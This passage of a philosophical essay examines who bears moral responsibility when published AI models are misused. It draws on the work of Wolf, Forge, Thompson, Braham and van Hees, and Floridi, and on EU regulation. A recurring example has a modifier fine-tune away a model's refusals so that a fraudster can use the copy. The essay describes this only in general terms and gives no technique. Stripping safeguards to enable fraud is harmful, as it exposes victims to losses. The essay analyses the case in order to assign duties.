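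American copyright law went further in the direction Howard wants. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected film studios' claim that Sony was liable because people copied films on its video recorders. The Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for its customers' infringements if the product is capable of substantial non-infringing use, so courts don't have to weigh the good uses against the bad. This has the great advantage of letting inventors know in advance whether they could be held liable. But the rule settled who should bear the cost of illicit copying, and there is no reason to assume it would be fair to people who lose their savings or their lives.

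Another reason to limit a developer's responsibility is that responsibility for users' conduct would give it power over them. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy discusses an old ruling that a railway may not refuse passengers because its officers know they are travelling to a gambling house. "Common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals," the court said. If railways and telephone companies had to answer for their customers' conduct, they would have to police it, and few people want a telephone company deciding which conversations to connect. Making a developer responsible for all misuse raises the same concern, because it would have to watch its users and restrict what they could discuss.

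The courts excused the carriers, however, because the law denied them any power to choose their customers. Developers have that power and use it whenever they train a model to refuse, so a company that declines to help with lock-picking can't claim to be as neutral as a railway. The argument therefore supports only a warning against asking too much of developers.

### A test with five features

In their 2019 paper *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, the computer ethicists Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky try to determine which software makers share responsibility for what others do with their products. They start from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's model of harms that result from many people's acts, none of them wrong in itself. Floridi draws the people as a network, with the things they had to work with on the left and the harm on the right. Responsibility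 starts at the harm and spreads back to everyone whose acts led to it. It stops at the things on the left, which Floridi treats as given.

Wolf and colleagues call this the fixed-history model. It leaves out whoever made the things on the left. If the published weights in the fraud case are among those things, along with the phone network and the victims' bank accounts, then the developer can't be blamed under this model. Wolf and colleagues' alternative, the chained-history model, adds a second network to the left of the first. This network includes the people who made the software, so they can be responsible too, though how responsible they are is a separate question.

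They use five features to choose between the two models:

- **Closeness to the hardware.** A seller of paint and canvas gets neither praise for a "Welcome Home" sign nor blame for a racist one. The software that runs a printer is like the paint, and its makers usually have nothing to answer for.
- **Risk.** Someone who supplies material for nuclear weapons has far more responsibility for later uses than someone who supplies timber.
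- **Sensitivity of the data.** A calculator handles only the numbers that people type in, whereas face-recognition software handles people's identities.
- **Control over future users, or knowledge of them.** A professor may show a class of security students how a recent attack worked. If she posts the same program on an open website, she has more to answer for.
- **Generality.** Every app on a phone uses the software for the touch screen, so its presence tells us nothing about whether an app is dangerous. Software for a special purpose carries the dangers of that purpose wherever it goes.

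Here is how a present-day general-purpose model fares.

| Feature | General-purpose model | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Far from it, with many layers of software in between | Chained |
| Risk | Can write convincing scams and help to break into computers | Chained |
| Sensitivity of data | Handles whatever users paste in, including medical and bank records | Chained |
| Control or knowledge of users | Hosted: accounts and bans, but nearly anyone can join. Open-weight: none | Chained, more clearly for open weights |
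| Generality | Countless uses that the developer didn't choose | Fixed |

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf reached much the same result when they applied the test to AI in *When AI Moves Downstream*. They hold that closeness to the hardware has no bearing on AI, that risk, data and lack of control favour the chained model, and that generality favours the fixed one. Some of their reasons don't carry over to misuse. They call AI inherently risky because it changes as it acquires new information, but a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the case for treating today's models as risky has to rest on what people can do with them. They count AI's data as sensitive because developers choose what to train on and can build prejudice into a model that way, which is a serious complaint but unrelated to fraud.

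Four features against one isn't decisive, since according to Wolf and colleagues the features aren't a checklist and none automatically takes priority. Generality might therefore outweigh the other four, and Howard presumably thinks it does. But one of Wolf and colleagues' own examples suggests otherwise. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused an interface through which Facebook let other companies reach its users' data. Wolf and colleagues concede that the interface was closer to a general utility than to a special tool, but they still apply the chained model because the data were sensitive and Facebook didn't know its business partner well enough to trust it.

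The reason generality counts in a maker's favour also does not apply to general-purpose models. Generality made the touch-screen software less dangerous because the software does the same thing for every app, harmless or not, and so contributes nothing specific to any wrong. A general-purpose model does something different for each user, and for the fraudster it wrote the lies. Its generality is the capacity to contribute something specific to almost any wrong, so the last row of the table and the row on risk describe the same property.

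Control is a strange feature too, because blame normally requires control, yet here a maker with less of it is more responsible. The professor takes a precaution by keeping her program in the classroom, and she gives up that precaution when she posts the program. So the feature measures how carefully the maker chose its audience. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that open-source developers' lack of control over users increases their responsibility, even when the developers have done nothing plainly wrong. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't know who downloaded them.

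On the other hand, Wolf and colleagues think that responsibility fades as the chain grows, because the makers of the original software find it harder to predict its final use. The modifier adds a link between the developer and the fraudster, but this lessens the developer's responsibility only if it made the fraud harder to predict. The extra link made it harder to predict who would commit the fraud, but not much harder to predict that someone would.

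Grodzinsky and colleagues also admit in the later paper that choosing between two models may be too crude. They draw on Goetze's view, discussed earlier, that computing professionals should take responsibility for some harms without being to blame for them. They imagine a programmer who contributes to open-source machine-learning software that someone else uses harmfully. The programmer may rightly feel regret and shame without being directly accountable. By contrast, someone who writes software for taking over other people's heart pacemakers is fully culpable when an assassin uses it. A careful developer of a general-purpose model is closer to the first programmer. But Grodzinsky and colleagues add that developers have a duty to anticipate problems before release and reduce them, and that those who neglect this duty are more directly accountable.

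### Knowing that it will happen without knowing who

Suppose a model has 1.2 billion users and one in a million intends to do serious harm with it. The developer should expect 1,200 such people. If each user's intentions are independent of the others', the actual number will almost certainly lie between 1,100 and 1,300, and the chance that there are none is less than 1 in 10^500. Even if only one user in a hundred million has such plans, the developer should expect 12, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 160,000.

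Yet the developer can't identify any of them. The odds are 999,999 to 1 that a randomly chosen user intends no serious harm. Banning someone on that evidence would be unjust, and banning everybody would punish 1,199,998,800 innocent people. As in the fraud case, the developer can foresee that misuse will occur but not any particular misuse.

The two kinds of foresight support different duties. A seller who knows that a particular customer plans a burglary has a reason to refuse that customer, while one who knows only that some customers plan burglaries has a reason to consider what the product does, how easily people can use it for crime, and how to provide it. Drug companies, for example, put child-resistant caps on bottles without knowing which children would otherwise swallow the pills.

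Howard could object that this argument would also blame the makers of browsers and word processors, since the arithmetic applies equally to them. But foreseeing misuse isn't enough for blame. It only obliges a maker to do what it reasonably can, and a calculator company can do nothing, because a fraudster's sums look just like a grocer's. Wolf and colleagues make a similar point about the part of an operating system that moves data around in memory. It treats all data alike, so its developers aren't responsible for what the data contain, but they might be if they had written it to inspect the data and treat some differently.

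A language model's answer depends on what the user asks for, so a developer can train it to refuse some requests and thereby act on the misuse it foresees to a degree that the makers of calculators can't. How much this helps depends on how clearly a request shows the user's intent. A request for a script to defraud pensioners makes the intent plain, but a request for a short message telling a mother that her child has lost their phone and needs $500 could come from a thief or from the child. The comparison with a word processor is fair for requests like the message to the mother, because they don't show whether the user is honest.

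The 1,200 people only have intentions, and they may not get any real help from the model or succeed, but the same reasoning applies. If one in a hundred of them succeeds because of the model, the developer should expect 12 serious harms.

### Answering for what one foresaw

John Forge, a philosopher of science, agrees with Uniacke that people can be answerable for harm they foresaw but did not intend. In his own chapter of the collection edited by Rappert and Selgelid, he describes the standard view as holding people responsible only for what they intend. He finds that eminent Oxford philosophers have endorsed this view but that no one has argued for it convincingly. His example is a physicist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel to get rid of hazardous waste, knowing that the same process yields material for bombs. She says the bombs are beside the point because she doesn't intend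 them. Forge replies that we hold people responsible all the time for what they foresee.

On Forge's own account, the wide view, people are responsible for what they intended, what they foresaw, and sometimes what they should have foreseen. What they should have foreseen depends on their role. A swimmer who fails to notice a drowning toddler isn't to blame in the way the lifeguard is, because watching the pool is the lifeguard's job. Forge thinks scientists have a similar role, since everyone knows by now that science affects people, often profoundly. A developer that never asked how criminals might use its model is to blame in the same way as the lifeguard.

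In *The Responsible Scientist*, Forge argues that scientists can sometimes, but not always, foresee where their work will lead, according to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of the same title. He answers the usual objection that nobody can predict this by saying that scientists predict applications whenever they apply for a patent. But he grants that the results of real innovation, where several lines of research come together, can surprise everyone.

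Most misuse of general-purpose models is predictable. Nobody could have listed in advance everything people now do with language models, but fraud, harassment and blackmail are old crimes that depend on producing words. Anyone who defends developers on the grounds that they cannot prevent all misuse of a general-purpose model is also predicting that some will occur.

The reviewers criticise Forge for judging scientists as isolated individuals and ignoring the pressures on them, such as competition for money and orders from superiors. The criticism is fair for a theory about single researchers, but it matters less for a developer, which is a company whose managers set objectives and decide on releases. According to the reviewers, Forge accepts that organisations with established roles and procedures can be responsible as a body.

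Under the wide view, a developer who must answer for a misuse may still have a good answer. Forge suggests a strict test, in which researchers justify a project as if the bad use were its main purpose, and then cite the good uses as reasons not to abandon it. Only good uses that prevent harm count, which fits his view that scientists must avoid doing harm but are merely encouraged to prevent it. A developer could cite a model's help with medical diagnosis, but not its help with holiday plans, translation or office work.

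That seems too strict for anything but weapons, which were Forge's main concern. It would have made the telephone hard to justify, since many people would say its chief benefit was letting them talk to each other. But he is right to place the burden on the maker. On this approach, the developer has to show how a model's good uses justify making it, and simply saying that it has many is not enough. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), on companies whose civilian products are likely to end up in wars, is more generous. It argues that developers are responsible for reasonably foreseeable outcomes but can reduce or even eliminate that responsibility by taking technically feasible precautions.

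### The makers of a deepfake tool

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed members of an open-source deepfake project, whose software replaces one person's face with another's in videos. Deepfake software is much narrower than a general-purpose model, and an earlier study had found that 96 per cent of the deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. The project's members nevertheless defended their software in much the same terms as Howard.

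Eleven men took part, including programmers, moderators and users, with a median of two years in the project. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two took place by text chat. The researchers transcribed the interviews and sorted the responses into themes. They chose this project because its leaders publicly condemned unethical uses. They warn that participants' accounts may not match their conduct and that other communities may differ. So we can't infer from the study how common any of these arguments is, but it does show what conscientious makers say when pressed.

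Several participants blamed the project's licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose. One leader said that as a result "we can't do anything about that". This was nearly true by then, since changing the licence would have needed the agreement of many anonymous contributors. But the same leader had helped to choose it, and people who limit their own options can't use those limits as an excuse, at least if they could have foreseen the result. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises other interviews, held by Widder and Nafus, in which software engineers likewise accepted responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. This view is especially convenient for people who have chosen how much they control, because it lets them reduce their responsibility by controlling less.

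Participants also saw no point in building in a filter against pornography, because anyone could remove it. But one of them thought that most people who want such videos have little interest in how the software works, and that a filter would stop many of them, though not very good programmers. He was surely right that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people get round it. A leader gave a better reason for leaving it out. If the official version had a filter, users would move to a copy with no filter, moderators or ethical rules. This is a real consideration, but it is a prediction that the project never tested.

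Others said that the software was just a tool. "If I painted something offensive, you can't blame the paint manufacturer," one said, and another made the same comparison with Photoshop. Wolf and colleagues also use paint as an example of a blameless product, but they would assign a manufacturer some responsibility if one kind of spray paint turned out to be particularly useful for large-scale graffiti and the manufacturer did nothing to discourage this. Software that specialises in swapping faces looks more like the spray paint. Comparing software to paint also assumes that tools have no influence on what people do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies help to shape what people perceive and do, as a search engine does by ranking results.

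Some participants hoped that a flood of deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video and so "inoculate" people against deception. This could help with fake news, if it didn't also lead people to dismiss genuine footage. It doesn't help a woman whose face appears in pornography, because the video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Other participants were reassured by the belief that deepfakes were too crude and too hard to make to do much damage. But the leaders were working to make them more realistic, and one said he aimed to make the technology as accessible as possible.

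These men did not disown all responsibility. They had written a public statement against making deepfakes without consent. They banned people who asked for help with pornography and refused to teach them, which was an obstacle because beginners in the project need a lot of help. Some of this was to protect the project's reputation, after Google had dropped it from search results and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login page. Grodzinsky and colleagues, discussing the same interviews, reject the idea that an open licence ends developers' responsibility. They think a strong ethical link remains between developers and later users even where the legal one is weak.

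One leader, by contrast, sometimes learned from the crash reports the software could send him that a user had been making pornography. He told the interviewers that he tried not to read that part, because he needed the reports to improve the software, and he acknowledged that someone could argue he should ban such people on sight. As he said, he couldn't have stopped them from running their copies. But unlike a maker who knows only that some users are doing wrong, he knew of particular users, and he could have shut them out of the forums where they got help.

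## How is responsibility shared when many hands contribute to one harm?

The deepfake project had many anonymous contributors, so each could truthfully say that they couldn't change its licence alone. Officials in large governments are often in the same position. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands.

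AI misuse can also involve many hands. Besides the model's maker and the user, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* names the people who build software around a model, the firms that deploy that software and the people who maintain the systems under attack.

### Blaming the leader, or everyone

People often blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) objects that this practice benefits leaders. An official who announces "I accept full responsibility" looks brave and reassures the public, and the inquiry into who did what tends to end there. The official typically suffers few consequences. Likewise, an AI company's chief executive who takes responsibility for a wave of fraud may spare the company from explaining who decided to skip testing.

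Blaming the whole organisation is no better, since it makes everyone equally guilty or excuses everyone. Wikisum's *Thompson*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 paper, gives the example of people who protested against a bad decision, who usually seem less responsible than colleagues who kept quiet.

Thompson prefers to judge each person separately. In his view, officials are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He calls these the causal and volitional criteria. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains that describing the outcome precisely helps identify who is responsible. Asking who caused the damage from an oil spill may identify no one, but asking who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well may identify several people. In the same way, no single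 person is responsible for "AI fraud", but somebody at the developer decided how thoroughly to test the model's refusals.

Officials usually excuse themselves by denying one of the two criteria. Those who say "It's not my job" deny causation, and according to Wikisum, Thompson accepts this excuse only from people whose office is remote from the decision. Advisers may add that somebody else made the final choice, which is the argument from intervening agency again. Thompson thinks the strength of this argument depends on how much influence the adviser had. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, since everyone involved could use it.

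Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible when a drilling team ignores a procedure, even without having foreseen that specific mistake, if the executive should have known such mistakes were likely, for instance because the company rewarded speed. This supports the broader reading of the knowledge condition, which requires only that a developer could have foreseen fraud of this kind.

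When an official says "I had no choice", it usually means that the official disliked every option. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still chooses. Thompson would ask which options were realistically open and judge the official on those. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. A developer that says competition forced it to release a model should likewise explain what stopped it from improving the safeguards first.

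### What computing adds

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. Programmers made errors, but the manufacturer also left out hardware that would have caught them and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Operators had grown used to error messages and carried on despite them.

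Nissenbaum thinks three further habits make it harder to hold anyone accountable. People accept bugs as a natural feature of software, so nobody has to answer for a particular bug. They blame the computer and stop looking for a person who is responsible. And software companies claim all the rights of ownership while their licences disclaim liability for what the product does.

Developers of general-purpose models likewise describe ways round their refusals as flaws that no one can wholly prevent, users say that the AI wrote the message, and the licences of open-weight models commonly disclaim liability. In answer to the first of these, Nissenbaum argues that even if some bugs are inevitable, a maker can still be at fault for those that careful work would have caught, so the profession needs an explicit standard of care. She also argues for strict liability for defective consumer software,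 meaning that the producer pays whether or not it was careless, because producers are best placed to prevent defects.

She keeps accountability separate from the duty to pay. The victims in the running example lost $500,000, so whatever one party repays reduces what the others owe. But even if the developer paid the whole sum, the modifier would still have to answer for publishing a copy of the model without refusals.

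### A test for each contributor

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that people have been too quick to declare responsibility lost among many hands. They analyse such cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

1. The person chose autonomously, which requires little more than being able to plan and act on reasons.
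2. What the person did was a causal factor in the outcome.
3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They use the NESS condition for causation because it works well when there are more contributors than needed. Suppose a tree trunk has trapped a jogger and three people lift it, though two would have been enough. None of the three was necessary for the rescue. But any two were sufficient, and each member of a pair was necessary for that pair to be sufficient, so all three helped cause the rescue.

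For the third condition, Braham and van Hees introduce a measure called avoidance potential. An option's avoidance potential is the number of combinations of choices other people might realistically make in which that option would not contribute to the outcome. A person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise if some other option had a higher avoidance potential and it would have been reasonable to demand that they take it.

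Suppose the victims in the fraud case lose their money only if the developer publishes the weights, the modifier strips out the refusals, and the fraudster uses the altered copy. Each act then meets the NESS condition and is a causal factor.

Suppose the modifier and the fraudster can each act or hold back, and all four combinations of their choices are realistic. If the developer publishes the weights, it contributes to the loss only when both of the others act, so publishing has an avoidance potential of 3. Keeping the weights has an avoidance potential of 4, because the loss then never happens. The developer is therefore responsible for the loss if one could reasonably have asked it to keep the weights. The modifier and the fraudster have the same figures, 3 for acting and 4 for holding back, and it makes no difference who acted last.

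The three parties differ in how reasonable it is to ask them to hold back. The fraudster would give up only a chance to steal. The modifier would give up little, unless he was a security researcher with a good reason to publish. But the developer would have to deny the weights to everyone who wanted them for honest purposes. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what counts as a reasonable demand, so anyone who uses their test still has to argue for a standard of their own.

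A real developer has more than two options. Suppose it could also publish the model with refusals that take the modifier months to remove instead of an afternoon. The modifier can now do nothing, work for an afternoon or work for months. The fraudster still has two options, so their choices can combine in six ways.

| Developer's choice | Combinations in which it contributes to the fraud | Avoidance potential |
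|---|---|---|
| Publish with weak refusals | 2 | 4 |
| Publish with sturdier refusals | 1 | 5 |
| Keep the weights | 0 | 6 |

Perhaps it would be unreasonable to demand that the developer withhold the weights, because too many honest users would lose out, but reasonable to demand the sturdier refusals. In that case, a developer that published the weak version is responsible for the fraud, while one that published the sturdier version is not, even if the modifier spends months removing the refusals and the fraud goes ahead. The second developer is still a cause of the fraud, but it did everything anyone could reasonably ask.

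Counting combinations is crude because it gives an afternoon's work the same weight as several months' work. Braham and van Hees's later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, refers instead to the probability that an act will contribute. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that someone would strip out weak refusals and a 30 per cent chance that they would strip out sturdier ones, and that a fraudster is certain to use any altered copy. The sturdier refusals then cut the developer's chance of contributing to fraud by two thirds.

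The test doesn't measure degrees of responsibility. Under it, a developer is responsible whether it skipped one easy precaution or took none. Braham and van Hees also assume that everyone knows which results follow from which choices, but a real developer may say it didn't know how easily people could remove the model's refusals. Their test therefore has to be combined with something like Thompson's treatment of ignorance.

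### A developer with no way out

Suppose instead that armed men take the developer's staff hostage and threaten to kill them unless it publishes the weights. It does so, and the modifier and the fraudster act as before. Publishing the weights is still a causal factor in the fraud, and refusing would still have had a higher avoidance potential. But nobody could reasonably demand that the developer let its staff die, so it is not responsible for the fraud. Braham and van Hees say the same about a driver who surrenders his car to an armed man, who then uses it in a bank robbery that injures innocent people. The modifier and the fraudster were under no threat, so they are as responsible as before.

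Whether someone is responsible depends on how far back one looks. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee member who voted against a bad decision. She seems not to be responsible if one looks only at the vote, but she may be if the vote couldn't have taken place without her agreement to join the committee. Similarly, if the developer had ignored warnings of a raid and allowed any employee to publish the weights from a laptop, it would be responsible for the fraud because of that earlier negligence, even though it had no reasonable choice on the day.

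### Voids and fragments

Sometimes people's actions together lead to a bad outcome for which none of them is responsible. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither had an option that made this less likely, so neither is responsible. Braham and van Hees call such a case a responsibility void.

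Deliberate fraud leaves no responsibility void, because the fraudster meets every condition for responsibility. But some of the harm from misuse builds up from many contributions. Suppose several companies publish models that make impersonation so cheap that people stop trusting phone calls from their own relatives. This resembles the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin shared land by grazing too many animals on it, although no herder could have ruined it alone.

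Braham and van Hees argue that herders who together ruin their land by overgrazing can't escape responsibility. Suppose the land would have survived if any one of them had held back. Then each herder was a cause of the damage, and each could have kept fewer animals, which is reasonable to ask unless the herder's family would have starved. By the same reasoning, companies that develop models can't escape responsibility by blaming one another if each could reasonably have published a safer model.

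People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee appoints Ben, a theorist, by the chair's casting vote. A member who voted for Alice, also a theorist, shares responsibility for the choice of a theorist but not for the choice of a man. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility.

The fraud case is fragmented too, if one could reasonably have asked all three parties to hold back. The developer alone is responsible for the weights being public, the developer and the modifier for a copy without refusals being public, and all three for the victims' losses. The developer is thus responsible for the most features and the fraudster for the fewest. Since nobody would conclude that the developer is the worst of the three, counting features can't measure blame. One has to judge how much each feature matters, and Braham and van Hees worry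 that people who want to avoid blame can contest every such judgement. If a victim asked for her $500 back, each party might tell her that its own part was minor.

Braham and van Hees prove that no set of rules can rule out both voids and fragments unless there is a dictator, someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. Nobody in the fraud case has that power. The developer can prevent the fraud by keeping the weights, but it can't make the other two act. Any rules for such a chain therefore risk either voids or fragments. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragments, because a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a corporate disaster. Their proof shows only that some combination of choices leads to one problem or the other, and that combination may be rare.

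### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi, whose network model Wolf and colleagues revised, avoids these difficulties by not asking who was at fault. He argues in his 2016 article *Faultless Responsibility* that everyone whose acts led to the harm is by default responsible for all of it, whatever they knew or intended. He compares this with strict liability. His aim is to give the whole network a reason to do better next time.

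Floridi's scheme leaves no voids or fragments, since everyone who contributes is responsible for the whole harm. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because he drops the requirement that people could reasonably have avoided contributing. The obvious objection is that a developer that spent months strengthening its model's refusals would be as responsible as one that never tested them, if both models played a part in the same harm.

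Floridi can reply that he isn't blaming either developer, since responsibility without fault doesn't call for resentment or rebuke. That answers the charge of unjust blame, but responsibility must impose some burden if it is to change anyone's behaviour, and the careful developer would then have to bear it too. It would do so less often than the careless one, because its model would contribute to fewer harms, so it would still have a reason to take care. But it would also bear a burden for other people's carelessness, which it can't control. Thompson warns that sanctions are less likely to work on people who can't reasonably believe they are responsible.

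Floridi's scheme also fits misuse badly, because he designed it for acts that aren't wrong in themselves, and fraud is wrong in itself. At most, it could apply to the people who supplied the fraudster without doing anything wrong themselves.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a milder way to share responsibility. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends it as a supplement to ordinary liability. Young was writing about exploitation in companies, where people excuse themselves by saying they didn't know, worked for someone else or had no power. She held that everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going shares responsibility for it, in addition to any liability of those at fault. This responsibility is chiefly a duty to work with others to change the process. A careful developer could accept such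 a duty, for example by helping banks and telephone companies detect fraud, without accepting guilt for what the fraudster did.

Tasks shared by everyone are easy to neglect. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes a forward-looking version of the problem of many hands, in which people need to act together to achieve something. Young's approach addresses this version, but may not solve it unless someone also decides who does what.

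### Engineer, manager and board

A developer is itself an organisation with many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, those who hold a group responsible trace its responsibility to what its members do as a group, not to each member's free will.

Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible when no member is. In his example, which Braham and van Hees discuss, workers vote on whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. The example is easy to adapt to a model release, where three managers vote on three questions and the company publishes the weights if a majority answers yes to each.

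| | Are the benefits large? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Is the remaining harm tolerable? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The company publishes the weights even though every manager thinks it shouldn't. Since each manager can truthfully say they disagreed with the decision, Pettit would conclude that only the company is to blame. Braham and van Hees reply that the managers may also be to blame if they could reasonably have voted insincerely, because a manager who answered no to all three questions put to the vote would not have contributed to the release.

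The managers could have asked for a vote on the release itself. Voting insincerely would have been a poor remedy, since the committee exists to give honest expert judgements about safeguards. If the managers foresaw the outcome and said nothing, it is hard to see why the company alone should be held responsible for it.

Thompson thinks that whether a company is a moral agent matters less than philosophers suppose. We can fine or condemn a company whether or not it is one, and either way individual people suffer the consequences and have to put things right. He accepts holding companies responsible as long as others are held responsible too.

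Suppose an engineer at the developer discovers that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and she tells her manager. The manager, whose bonus depends on the launch date, leaves this out of his report to the board. The board approves the release without asking how the safeguards were tested.

The engineer helped build the model, so she is one of the causes of the fraud. Whether she did enough depends on what else she could reasonably have been expected to do. Writing directly to the board would have carried little risk in a company that protects staff who do so, but she might have lost her job in one that doesn't. The manager is easier to judge, because he knew about the problem and only had to write it down.

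On Thompson's account, the directors' ignorance is a weak excuse. People who reward speed should expect bad news not to reach them, and the directors had the authority to ask for the test results. They could also have changed the bonuses, which neither the engineer nor the manager could do.

Even if everyone inside the company receives the right amount of blame, the total may look small compared with the harm, as Thompson finds in most large disasters. For example, leaving a paragraph out of a report is a minor dishonesty, but it could lead to thousands of frauds. This mismatch is one reason to hold the company responsible as well, since it can pay far more compensation than any manager could.

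### Assigning duties in advance

Because individual blame has these limits, Thompson turned in his later work to how organisations assign responsibility beforehand. After a failure, he wants investigators to separate individuals' mistakes from defects in how the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint named overseers to look for such defects and correct them or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this job, it will be clear that they are to blame for the neglect, however many people contributed to the next disaster.

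Overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead ignorance. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an industry have usually worked in it.

Thompson illustrates the proposal with three failures. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals and emphasised a "failure of imagination", a diagnosis that assigned no one a specific task. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a single American agency was supposed to both promote and regulate offshore drilling. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the safety of the investments the banks were selling. Thompson favours giving conflicting tasks to separate bodies, and he likes a plan under which an independent board would pick the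 rating agency while the bank still paid.

Developers face similar conflicts of interest. A safety team can hardly be independent if it answers to the executive in charge of launches, and an outside tester has a reason not to disappoint the developer that picks and pays it. An independent board could assign the testers here as well.

*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024) presents an economic model of teams in which jointly responsible members free-ride on the team's reputation. Declaring one member responsible solves the problem, but only if nobody can punish the others. That condition might be tolerable among colleagues, but it would be absurd in a case of fraud, because naming the developer as the one responsible party would mean sparing the fraudster. Duties along a chain of separate companies and strangers therefore have to be divided by task.

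The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides some duties between the providers of general-purpose models and those who modify them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that providers must give certain users information and documentation about their models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models and keep them adequately secure. The Act's introductory text recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, which implies that someone who modifies a model may become a provider with their own duties.

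Few modifiers will count as providers. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the modifier in the running example would not have a provider's duties. Computing power reasonably indicates how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but it doesn't reliably show how much protection they have removed.

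Williams and colleagues see the modifiers as a possible gap in the law. Someone who fine-tunes a model can make it more dangerous on purpose, but also by accident, as when a legitimate improvement turns out to be useful for causing harm. They compare three policies:

- **Regulating modifiers directly.** Modifiers might have to test the altered model for dangerous abilities and report incidents. But they are numerous and scattered, many are small, and they may know too little about the original model to judge the risk.
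- **Regulating the original developers.** Developers might have to build in certain safeguards and restrict what others can modify. But they can't foresee every modification, and they may become too restrictive. If their precautions fail, a regulator might have no power to deal with the modifier.
- **Making no new rules.** Governments could clarify how the law of civil wrongs applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance, which may not be enough.

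They recommend issuing guidance, making any regulation of the original developers cover the risks of modification, and being ready to add narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

It makes sense to start with the original developers, because they generally have the money and staff to act, and when they intend to publish weights, they can act before any copies exist. An anonymous modifier who wants to remove a model's refusals will ignore voluntary guidance and probably most regulations too. A regulator may therefore reasonably demand more of the developer than of the modifier, even though a modifier who deliberately removes safeguards is more to blame than a developer that tried to make them last.

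### What experts expect of developers

Many specialists agree that much of the work falls to developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

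The study covered 24 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible for addressing it) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert answered only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They agreed on this for most risks, particularly malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

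Each of these ratings combines obligation, capability and causal influence, the three parts of Saeri and colleagues' definition of responsibility. An expert might have given developers a 5 because developers ought to act first, because they have the skills, or because their inaction would contribute to the harm. The ratings don't show which reason an expert had, and they aren't judgements of blame, since none of these reasons implies that a developer has already done anything wrong.

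The study is even less informative about users. Saeri and colleagues rate users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high in another. They also put all users into one category, so a fraudster gets the same rating as a student who wants help with an essay.

The choice of experts may have affected the results too. People who volunteer for a survey about the risks of AI may be more worried than their colleagues, and 79 per cent of the participants came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about who is responsible are harder to settle because they depend largely on how much weight people give to remote causes of a harm compared with immediate ones.

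## Does it matter that someone else would have supplied the same capability?

The fraudster in the running example used one developer's weights, but several companies publish capable models, and another company's might have worked just as well. The developer can therefore argue that if it had kept its weights private, a competitor would have released something similar and the same thousand people would still have lost $500 each.

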